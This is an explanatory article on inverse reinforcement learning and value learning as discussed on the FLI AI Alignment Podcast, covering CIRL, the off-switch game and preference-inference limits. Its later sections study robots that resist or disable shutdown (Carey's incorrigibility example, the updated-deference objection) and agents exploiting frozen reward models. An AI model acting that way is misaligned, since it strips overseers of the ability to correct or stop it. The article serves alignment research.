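# Value learning and inverse reinforcement learning on the FLI AI Alignment Podcast, 2018 to 2019

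## The podcast and the problem of learning what people want

Value learning is a branch of AI safety research that aims to have AI systems learn what people want instead of giving them a fixed objective. One of its central techniques is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Between April 2018 and October 2019, five interviews on the FLI AI Alignment Podcast covered IRL, the reasons to doubt it, and several ideas for repairing or replacing it.

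The Future of Life Institute, an organisation with projects on the risks of AI and nuclear weapons, launched the AI Alignment Podcast in April 2018. Lucas Perry, who worked on those projects, hosted it. He wanted to talk to ethicists, psychologists and governance researchers as well as programmers, and the institute put a full transcript of each conversation online. His first guest was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018). Rohin Shah, another Berkeley student, followed on 18 December in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), and spent much of the interview explaining why he had become less enthusiastic about inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell returned on 17 January to discuss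 treating a person and a robot as one system, in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019). On 17 September, Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute presented his plan for turning a person's conflicting preferences into a single numerical ranking of outcomes, in *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook, discussed his new book on 8 October in *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell was an adviser to both Hadfield-Menell and Shah, so four of the five interviews were with people from one research group.

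### The trouble with writing it down

The obvious alternative to learning what people want is to write it down. In the April 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell distrusted that approach because of Goodhart's law, an old idea from social science: "once a metric becomes an objective, it ceases to become a good metric." Perry gave the example of test scores, which are informative about ability while nobody is optimising for them. Once a school's future depends on its scores, it will find ways to raise them that don't improve ability. Hadfield-Menell thought this was bleak news for anyone who plans to program a very powerful system through an objective, because whatever the programmer writes down will probably only correlate with what the programmer wants.

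Hadfield-Menell used the example of YouTube's recommendation engine, which a New York Times opinion piece had just criticised for steering viewers towards radical videos. YouTube was optimising for engagement, and viewers who are being radicalised are very engaged. He attributed part of the problem to the people who make the videos, who had discovered that outrage gets more response. Eighteen months later Russell gave a harsher account of social media algorithms that maximise click-through. He suggested, with a little hedging, that besides finding what users like, these algorithms gradually shifted users towards the extremes, where their clicks are easier to predict. A weaker claim is enough to illustrate Goodhart's law, namely that engagement was a fair proxy for what viewers value until a powerful optimiser began maximising it.

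Russell calls the underlying design the "standard model" of AI: a person specifies an objective and the machine optimises it. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to go to the airport. Under the standard model, getting there becomes the car's entire purpose. If the hospital then calls because the passenger's child is in the emergency room, or traffic makes the passenger miss the last flight, the passenger no longer wants to go, but the car's objective stays the same. Another person would have understood the request as one small part of what the passenger cares about. Russell sees the same flaw in economics, control theory, operations research and statistics, which all maximise or minimise some quantity that comes from outside the theory. He argues that the design has been tolerable because machines have been stupid. An engineer who gets the objective wrong can reset the machine and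 try again, but not once the machine is more capable than the engineer.

In his second interview, Hadfield-Menell pointed out that much of AI practice already consists of such retries. A designer writes an objective, runs the optimiser, looks at the behaviour, then rewrites the objective and runs it again, but the published theory leaves out this loop. He also explained why a wrong objective is worse than mistaken beliefs about physics. A robot can correct those beliefs by pushing things and seeing what happens, but doing so gives it no evidence about what its designer wanted it to do.

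### How inverse reinforcement learning works

The theory that leaves the loop out is the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of decisions over time. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it, the model has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. The reward function scores states or actions. A policy is a rule saying what the agent does in each state, and the value of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect:

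V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for the policy with the highest value. Hadfield-Menell called misspecified objectives "a bug in the theory" because the model starts with a reward function and leaves out the question of whether it is the right one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the problem by starting with behaviour and inferring the reward. For example, a learner might infer a driver's reward from recordings of their driving. The learner is usually given every part of the decision process except the reward, including the situations the car can be in, the actions open to the driver and how the car responds. It is also given the demonstrations, which are sequences of states and the actions the driver took in them. The researcher typically fixes the form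 of the reward in advance, often as a weighted sum of features such as speed, distance from the next car and harshness of braking, so the learner only has to find the weights. It guesses some weights, computes how a driver with those weights would behave, and compares the result with the recordings. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatch and repeats the process until the mismatch is small. Computing the driver's behaviour takes most of the computing time because each new guess creates a new decision problem to solve. The result is a reward function, for instance one that puts a lot of weight on distance and very little on speed.

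Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any driver. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by a rule of thumb, favouring rewards under which the observed action beats the next-best action by a wide margin. For some purposes the ambiguity does little harm. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function.

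The early methods also assumed that the expert behaves optimally, and Shah explained to Perry what that costs. If the learner takes human behaviour to be the best possible, it will infer a reward for which human behaviour is the best possible, and a machine that maximises this reward will do no better than the human did. Later methods adopted noisy rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often but make random errors. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, trace the change to two lines of work from 2007 and 2008. With a rationality parameter β added, the formula is:

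P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, and the sum runs over every action a′ available in that state. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person picks the best option almost every time. (Arora and Doshi divide by β instead of multiplying, so in their version a larger β means more noise.)

To see how the scoring works, suppose someone chooses between coffee and tea each morning, and there are two candidate reward functions. Under the first, coffee is worth 1 more than tea, and under the second it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, a person with the first reward function picks coffee with probability e/(e + 1), about 0.73, and tea with probability 0.27. For the second, these probabilities are swapped. Over five mornings the person takes coffee four times and tea once. Each coffee multiplies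 the odds in favour of the first reward function by e, the ratio of the two probabilities, and the one tea divides them by e. A learner that started with even odds ends with odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, so it assigns a probability of about 95% to this person preferring coffee.

Under the old assumption of perfect choice, the same five mornings would have ruled out both hypotheses, leaving only the conclusion that the person doesn't care. So the method needs the noise term to handle ordinary human data. The odds depend a good deal on how much noise one assumes. With β set to 3, the same mornings give odds of about 8,000 to 1. Since only the product of β and the difference in value enters the formula, we can't tell from these choices whether a person cares a lot and chooses carelessly or cares a little and chooses carefully.

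People also make systematic errors, which a model of random error does not capture. Shah's example was a graduate student who procrastinates, works frantically as a paper deadline approaches, and misses it. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour might conclude that graduate students like to miss deadlines. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can treat one missed deadline as a random error, but if the student misses them year after year, it will find it more and more likely that the student enjoys missing them.

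### Goals and alternatives

Any machine learning method needs some bias that controls how it generalises to new cases. Hadfield-Menell described IRL as just behaviour modelling with a bias towards treating the agent as trying to accomplish a goal. This bias helps when circumstances change. For example, a system might watch someone drive to work for a year before the city closes a bridge on the route. If it has copied the driver's policy, it has a rule for each junction on the old route but none for the detour. It can plan the detour itself if it has inferred that the driver wants to reach the office quickly and avoid tolls. Arora and Doshi give this as a main attraction of IRL, since even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward function still applies.

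Whether people fit the assumption well enough is still debated. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic and disputes the thesis that human behaviour is well modelled as approximately maximising a reward or utility function.

Perry tested the assumption with an extreme case, asking Shah about applying IRL to the Earth's ecosystem over time. Shah answered that IRL needs a description of what the agent could have done instead. If evolution is described as choosing among mutations, IRL will probably infer that it maximises reproductive fitness. But if it is described as able to create any organism at will, the same history makes it look very bad at maximising fitness, since it took millions of years to produce humans. Shah couldn't say what the alternatives would be for the laws of physics, so he didn't think it made much sense to ask what they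 optimise.

The available options matter because the denominator of the noisy-rationality formula sums over them. If the cupboard had no tea on those four coffee mornings, those mornings are no evidence of a preference between coffee and tea, and a learner that didn't know about the cupboard would have been confident in a preference for no reason. It is hard to list a person's options correctly. Russell remarked that he could, in principle, have taken out his phone during the interview and started trading stocks. He kept talking because he had agreed to do the podcast, and he had agreed because he had written the book. These commitments are part of a hierarchy that narrows the choices he faces at any moment. A learner that counted stock trading among his options might misjudge his attitude to money.

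### What the methods could do by 2018

By then IRL had some successes, mostly in problems that a modest set of numbers can describe. The best-known case Arora and Doshi describe is a remote-controlled helicopter. Researchers used IRL to extract an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight from recorded data, then used reinforcement learning on the resulting reward to teach the helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers used IRL to predict taxi drivers' routes. Russell was much more ambitious in 2019, counting everything people have ever written, and every film and television broadcast, as evidence about human preferences. In April 2018, Hadfield-Menell said that "we're still very far from many of these approaches being very practical."

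Tucker and colleagues reported in October 2018 that no inverse reinforcement learning algorithm had reached human level on Atari games, while reinforcement learning with access to the score beat humans on 70% of them. Part of the difficulty is that an Atari game state has 28,224 dimensions, compared with 376 for a challenging simulated humanoid robot. Tucker and colleagues adapted the best existing method and gave it eight demonstrations from a trained program rather than from people. In Catcher, a simple game of moving a paddle under falling blocks, it did about as well as the demonstrator. In the Atari racing game Enduro, it learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars, and it scored some points while the demonstrator scored over 400. They concluded that the field had substantially more powerful tools for optimising known objectives than for learning objectives.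 Goodhart's law suggests that this imbalance is a problem, because optimising an imperfect objective harder can make the results worse.

Learning from human comparisons was doing better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used no demonstrations. Instead, people watched pairs of video clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. A neural network learned a reward function that predicted these choices, while the agent trained on the current estimate of that function. The predictions used the same exponential formula as noisy rationality, with the clips as the options. The model also allowed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, because the formula alone implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward between two options grows, and human raters keep making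 mistakes.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Results on Atari games were more uneven. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent outperformed the standard algorithm on Enduro because the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but on Q*bert it never got past the first level.

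In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used demonstrations to get the agent started and comparisons to refine the reward. Across nine games, this combination beat pure imitation in seven and exceeded human performance in two, Pong and Enduro, though most of these runs used a program that judged by the game's true score instead of a human. Human judges did clearly worse than the program on three games. They tended to favour clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which trapped it in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

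In a side test that was their most informative experiment for value learning, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The learned objective had failed in the way Goodhart's law predicts for a written one. They found persistent exploitation only with frozen models. When the judge kept giving feedback during training, it could mark down each loophole as it began to appear in the agent's play.

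## Acting on an uncertain estimate of what a person wants

The frozen reward models in the Atari experiments failed because new agents optimised an estimate as if it were the real goal. Much of Hadfield-Menell's research aims to avoid that mistake. In his April 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he called IRL "a pure inference problem" that stops at figuring out what someone wants, whereas he studies what a system should then do to help. He proposed that the system remain uncertain about its objective and treat what people do as evidence about it.

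### A game with one shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in the simple plan of having a robot watch a person, infer a reward function and maximise it. First, the robot would adopt the person's desires as its own. People's behaviour in the morning reveals a desire for coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. Giving the robot the permanent aim of maximising the person's reward fixes this. The second flaw, which is harder to fix, is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person does the task efficiently, as if alone. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would slow down, explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is.

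Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), is a game between a human and a robot:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

Here S, T and γ are the states, transition rule and discount factor of a Markov decision process, except that T depends on both the human's actions (Aᴴ) and the robot's (Aᴿ). Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. The first state and a parameter θ are drawn from P₀, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, choose actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. Because the players share the reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although the reward function has no term for either.

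In the paper's toy example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human first makes two items, either two of a kind or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, but the robot knows only that θ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. If the robot expects the human to choose the same way, it infers from two staples that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more, for a combined value of 46.92. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, which raises the total to 51. The human's first step produces 0.02 less value, but the robot's produces 4.1 more. By the same arithmetic, one of each is the best opening for every θ from 41/92 to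 51/92, or roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

Whether one of each is a good demonstration depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on whether the person is teaching or just working. Hadfield-Menell therefore told Perry in his second Future of Life Institute interview that it makes no sense to ask how well a system is doing without asking how someone instructed it. On this view, a solution combines a teaching strategy with a learning strategy. The teacher might write a reward function, give demonstrations or compare pairs of options, and the learner might take any of these literally or treat them as clues to what the teacher wants.

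Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the value of teaching in a simulated navigation task. A program standing in for the human steered for the first half of the game while the robot ran a standard IRL algorithm. The robot then started from a random position and steered itself. An "expert" demonstrator went straight to the spot with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A teaching demonstrator gave up some reward to follow a more informative path, and in the paper's illustration it visited both high-reward areas. The researchers compared the two demonstrators on 500 random reward functions in each condition, with either 3 or 10 features. The teaching demonstrations significantly reduced the robot's regret, which is the reward it loses by not knowing the true reward function. This is good evidence that teaching helps even when the robot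 doesn't expect it, but the experiment doesn't show whether people teach this way, since no people took part.

Finding the best pair of policies takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision problem for a single agent, with θ as a hidden part of the state. The robot then needs to remember only its belief about θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the complexity by a further exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. The single-agent version also assumes that both players will follow a strategy worked out in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called "clearly infeasible in reality".

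By January 2019, Hadfield-Menell had come to see CIRL mainly as a new definition of rationality. AI researchers had borrowed from economics the ideal of an individual who is good at pursuing his or her own goals. CIRL instead treats the person and the machine as one agent and applies the standard of rationality to the pair. He thought this definition covered other safety proposals. In debate, for example, the machine's strategy is for AI systems to argue with each other, and the human's is to judge the argument.

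CIRL assumes that the person's preferences are fixed and that both players can see the whole state of the world. He agreed that this "is not an accurate model of the world". After talking with philosophers, he also thought that θ was closer to a person's welfare than to what most people mean by preferences. He defended assuming a fixed θ because it gave researchers a related problem on which they could make technical progress.

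### The off switch

A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether uncertainty about the objective would remove that reason. In their game, a robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, which amounts to disabling its off switch. It can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

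Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the human and is otherwise worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The paper proves more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the other two options and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad.

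People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human judges correctly with probability q. A good action then goes ahead with probability q, and a bad one slips through with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

10pq − 10(1 − p)(1 − q) = 10(p + q − 1)

Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). The difference is 10(q − p), so waiting beats acting only when q exceeds p.

| Robot's confidence p | Acting at once | Waiting, q = 1 | Waiting, q = 0.9 |
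|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

A robot dealing with someone who is right 90% of the time therefore stops deferring once its confidence passes 90%.

The fixed q is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled the human as noisily rational, so mistakes become rare when a lot is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

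Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions track the value of the action. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. The second term is larger in their example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows quite well what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

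Designers can't avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version in which the human first signals a preference and the robot estimates the human's utilities from it. If the human is fully rational, the robot again always keeps its switch. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot keeps it only if it is uncertain, and even uncertainty isn't always enough.

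### The price of obedience

In the 2018 interview, Hadfield-Menell acknowledged that a system that keeps learning about people will grow more confident, so we should expect it to lose its incentive to accept human control. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how this happens. In their model, a human who knows the reward parameters gives an order in each round, and the robot decides whether to follow it. The robot learns about the parameters only from the orders. Their simulations used a noisily rational human and 10 possible actions, each described by 10 features.

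"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that the best possible robot does at least as well in every round as one that always obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. As it learns, it disobeys more, until it follows only the optimal orders. The worse the human is at giving orders, the more the robot can eventually improve on always obeying, but the longer it takes to learn, because bad orders are noisy evidence of what the human wants.

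All of this assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might value. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't. When they gave the robot extra, irrelevant features, it was more obedient than it would have been with the correct model, and it still ended up with the full advantage over blind obedience. When they left out features that mattered to the human, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always followed orders. They advised erring on the side of a more complex model.

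They also devised a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. A robot that picks the reward function under which the human's orders are most probable should almost always agree with the first order it hears, since nearly any single order makes sense under some reward function. So the robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks what share of those orders it would have followed had each come first. If the share is well below 100 percent, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. This robot outperformed the one without the test when features were missing and did just as well when none were.

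Hadfield-Menell took this as a strong theoretical argument for corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Because we will almost never manage to tell a machine everything we care about, it should defer to us more than its own estimates would justify. He admitted that deference has a drawback. Clippy, the paperclip assistant in Microsoft Word, always went away when told to, but became a joke because it kept asking. He thought this failure was mild compared with a catastrophe, but expected companies to face market pressure to make their products less deferential anyway.

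### Treating a written reward as evidence

The fourth paper applied the same idea to ordinary engineering. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, started from the fact that a designer writes a reward function with particular environments in mind. They treated the written reward as evidence about the true one and assumed that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in those environments:

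P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w* · φ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the set of weights the designer wrote, w* is the true set, M̃ is the training environment, and φ(ξ) is the sum of the features along a path ξ. The expectation is over the paths that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. This is the noisy rationality model again, applied to the designer's choice of reward function. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of plausible true weights from the written ones.

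Their test was a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible, and tests it on maps of dirt and grass. The robot then meets lava, which the designer forgot. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training maps, so the written reward is no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Averaging over the plausible reward functions would ignore that uncertainty, because it leads to the same plan as using the mean reward function. The robot instead chooses the path whose worst-case reward is highest across a sample of plausible reward functions.

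In the simple version of the test, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, and it was less often misled by cells that looked like the target to only one of its two sensors. In a harder version, lava covered 5% of the test maps, and the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers describing each cell. The robot still avoided lava well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those numbers. All the methods did much worse when the designer had first trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

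Hadfield-Menell described the method to Perry as a partial defence against Goodhart's law, and it worked as one in a grid world. But a robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged would include a giant pot of gold. The method also requires the robot's candidate reward functions to include the true one or something close to it. The researchers expected that the robot would eventually need to use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions.

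### What counts as aligned

The robot described so far reasons almost perfectly and lacks one piece of information. Real systems also have limited computing power, and Hadfield-Menell found it surprisingly hard to say what "value-aligned" means for them. In 2018 he asked Perry to imagine a chess assistant whose suggestions are bad 90% of the time. Perry said he wouldn't call it aligned. Hadfield-Menell then explained that the program searches for moves using the correct test for winning, and always finds a win if there is one within ten steps, but usually can't search far enough. When he tells people about the search first, they almost always call the program aligned but stupid.

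He made the case harder by changing the heuristic, the rule of thumb the program uses to rank positions when it can't find a win. If an adversary chose the heuristic to make the player lose, the program would still have the right goal test, but he would probably not call it aligned. If the heuristic just happened to be bad, he wasn't sure. In 2019 he added a version that looks up all its answers from a stored table, so it contains nothing resembling a goal. Perry suggested measuring alignment by the chance that the system achieves the person's goal. Hadfield-Menell replied that this sounded like the ordinary question of whether a policy is optimal. CIRL doesn't resolve this, because it scores the person and the system together by the reward they collect, and a well-meaning bad player and a saboteur can collect the same amount.

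He also wanted to drop the assumption that people already know what they want. In the model he described in 2018, a person discovers how much they like a situation by entering it. The most helpful system then tends to help the person explore first, then watch how they act on what they have learned, and finally act on the preferences it has inferred. For someone new to a city, it might suggest a different restaurant each night, see which ones they return to, and then start booking for them. The person's underlying preferences are still fixed in this model. He did not know how to handle preferences that really change, or how a system should tell addiction from the discovery of something a person likes, which he said was not purely a computer science question.

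### When deference runs out

The harshest criticism of the off-switch result concerns the robot's initial beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot with a programming error. The human's parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky plan is worth 2 − 52θ, and a safe plan is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky plan at 2 + 52θ. It then expects the plan to be worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the human could reveal about θ, including an order to shut down, gives it a reason to stop. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the robot then carries out a plan worth −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the game's expected value, making it negative whatever orders the human gives.

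Carey then tried some repairs. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order raises the expected value to 0.9, unless the robot can avoid the state in which the order applies. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by carrying on works only if avoiding the button carries some penalty. Carey also objected more broadly that people need an off switch most when the rest of the design has failed, while the theorem holds only if the robot's prior and reward function contain no such errors. He wanted shutdown to depend on a weaker assumption, such as that one small verified module works.

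The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised a further objection in *updated deference*. In the off-switch argument, the robot accepts shutdown because people know something it doesn't. But the robot may do better by staying on, learning what people know by observing them, and then pursuing the goal itself. In the example with p = 0.6, deferring to someone who is right 90% of the time is worth 5. A robot that disabled the switch and found out for certain whether the action was good would get 6, minus whatever it lost in finding out. In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed as an important limitation that the human's decision was the robot's only source of information.

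Making it harder to infer what people want from their actions won't keep a robot deferring to them. The robot has a reason to defer only if people's actions reflect what they want, and in that case it can learn from those actions until it no longer needs to defer. A capable robot would also foresee that it will stop deferring later, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown now.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes responses from both sides of the dispute. It uses the term "assistance game", which has largely replaced "CIRL". Its example is an AI that has wrongly learned to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI asks people about the colour because it is uncertain, but once it has the answer it has no further use for them. Russell replied that having a machine search for human values is progress over writing them down, just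 as writing a square-root algorithm is progress over guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. He also maintained that the AI would let people switch it off for the reasons in the original paper, since it would start from a weak prior and converge only gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values could be much simpler than the values themselves, but said that if the rule leads to the wrong values, the AI will still never judge shutdown to be its best option.

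Much of this disagreement is about the prior. If the prior includes what the person really wants, and the robot learns correctly, then the robot stops deferring only when it no longer needs to, and the person loses little. If the prior leaves that out, more learning can make the robot more confident without making it more correct. Russell's weak prior is the right kind of answer, and Milli and colleagues' result on extra features supports it in a toy setting. Carey replies that reasoning over every possible world and every possible value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, any of which may leave out something important. Neither Russell's argument nor the theorem removes that difficulty.

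*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a simple example in which a person cannot correct a robot, at least in the short term. The two are building one of two block shapes, and only the person knows which. At a certain point, the person's shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. If the person places a block at the side, a standard IRL robot raises its probability for the person's shape from b to 2b/(1 + b). If b was below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, and the robot goes on to build the wrong shape. Placing the block on top would confirm the robot's mistaken belief. The person therefore has no way to stop the robot, however rational it assumes the person to be.

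Their remedy is the teaching behaviour from the original CIRL paper. Someone who wanted the other shape would do better to place the block on top, because that rules out the alternative. A robot that expects people to choose informative actions can therefore infer the person's shape from a block placed at the side. Lazarski and Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, one round of such reasoning identifies the goal in a single step, whatever the robot believed beforehand, as long as the goal is among those it considers. They write that computing optimal strategies for assistance games during use is still intractable outside such special cases.

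## Whether behaviour can reveal preferences

All the methods described so far assume some relationship between people's behaviour and what they want, such as perfect choice or random error. In his first Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell said that learning from data always requires some such assumption. Stronger assumptions let a system learn faster, but they also make it more likely to make an error it can't recover from. A system could escape this trade-off if it could learn both what people want and how they make mistakes from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough for this.

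### Three sources of ambiguity

Some ambiguity about a reward function is harmless. If we double every reward, or add 5 to each, the same actions remain best. We can't tell from any behaviour which version a person has, but a helper doesn't need to know.

Ambiguity can also arise because the observer has seen too few situations. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or may find it quicker. Seeing whether the driver still takes it when roadworks slow the traffic would help to show which. In principle, watching a perfectly rational driver in enough different environments removes this ambiguity.

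Armstrong and Mindermann added that the observer doesn't know how irrational the person is, and that observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily resolve the resulting ambiguity. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and the planner p, which includes all the person's biases and errors, turns R into a policy. Even an observer who knows the policy π perfectly, and so can predict what the person will do in every situation, can't infer R from π alone, because for any policy π and any reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward is. Questioning the person doesn't solve this, since their answers are part of their behaviour too.

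In his Future of Life Institute interview, Shah explained the theorem using a choice between fruits. If he picks an apple over an orange, he may like apples and be good at getting what he likes, or he may like oranges and have a bias that always makes him choose the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's paper adds a third possibility, that he has no preference at all.

| Planner | Reward for apple | Reward for orange | Predicted choice | Best fruit to bring him |
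|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent (takes the apple whatever the rewards) | 0 | 0 | Apple | Either |
| Greedy (takes the highest reward) | 1 | 0 | Apple | Apple |
| Anti-greedy (takes the lowest reward) | −1 | 0 | Apple | Orange |

All three explanations predict the choice perfectly, and they will keep doing so however often he chooses.

Armstrong and Mindermann measured the possible harm as the helper's regret, the reward it misses out on. They applied an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals:

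max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

For any policy π the helper follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the helper has to bring one of two fruits. The worst possible regret is 2, when it brings a fruit worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Tossing a coin keeps the expected regret to at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less. A helper might do much better in practice, but nothing in the person's behaviour rules out the worst case.

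### Why simplicity doesn't help

Many explanations often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Explaining a man's choice of apples by saying that he hates them and always chooses wrongly seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore asked whether a preference for simplicity would pick out the right planner and reward. They measured the complexity of each planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

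If a program produces a fitting pair, adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward makes it produce the policy. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each pair in the fruit table takes only a few extra lines to build from the policy, so these useless explanations are among the simplest available. With the greedy planner, for example, the reward function gives 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else. Reversing the signs of both planner and reward also takes little extra code, so a person's real reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

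The explanation we would accept as reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment the paper cites, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to quantify effects like this and settle what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about with each other and with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann presented the claim of greater complexity as a conjecture, with mostly qualitative arguments for it.

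The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the reasonable explanation is the single character 0 and all the others are extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann excluded such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which operations like reversing a sign have short programs, but they left the meaning of "short" to intuition. They called these results "semi-formal". In his 2019 Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong said that inferring rationality and preferences together was "mathematically completely impossible" and called this a rigorous result. That is fair for the one-line theorem but too strong for the claim about simplicity. Still, the most worrying part of that claim, the sign reversal, only requires a language in which a minus sign takes little code, as it does in all ordinary programming languages.

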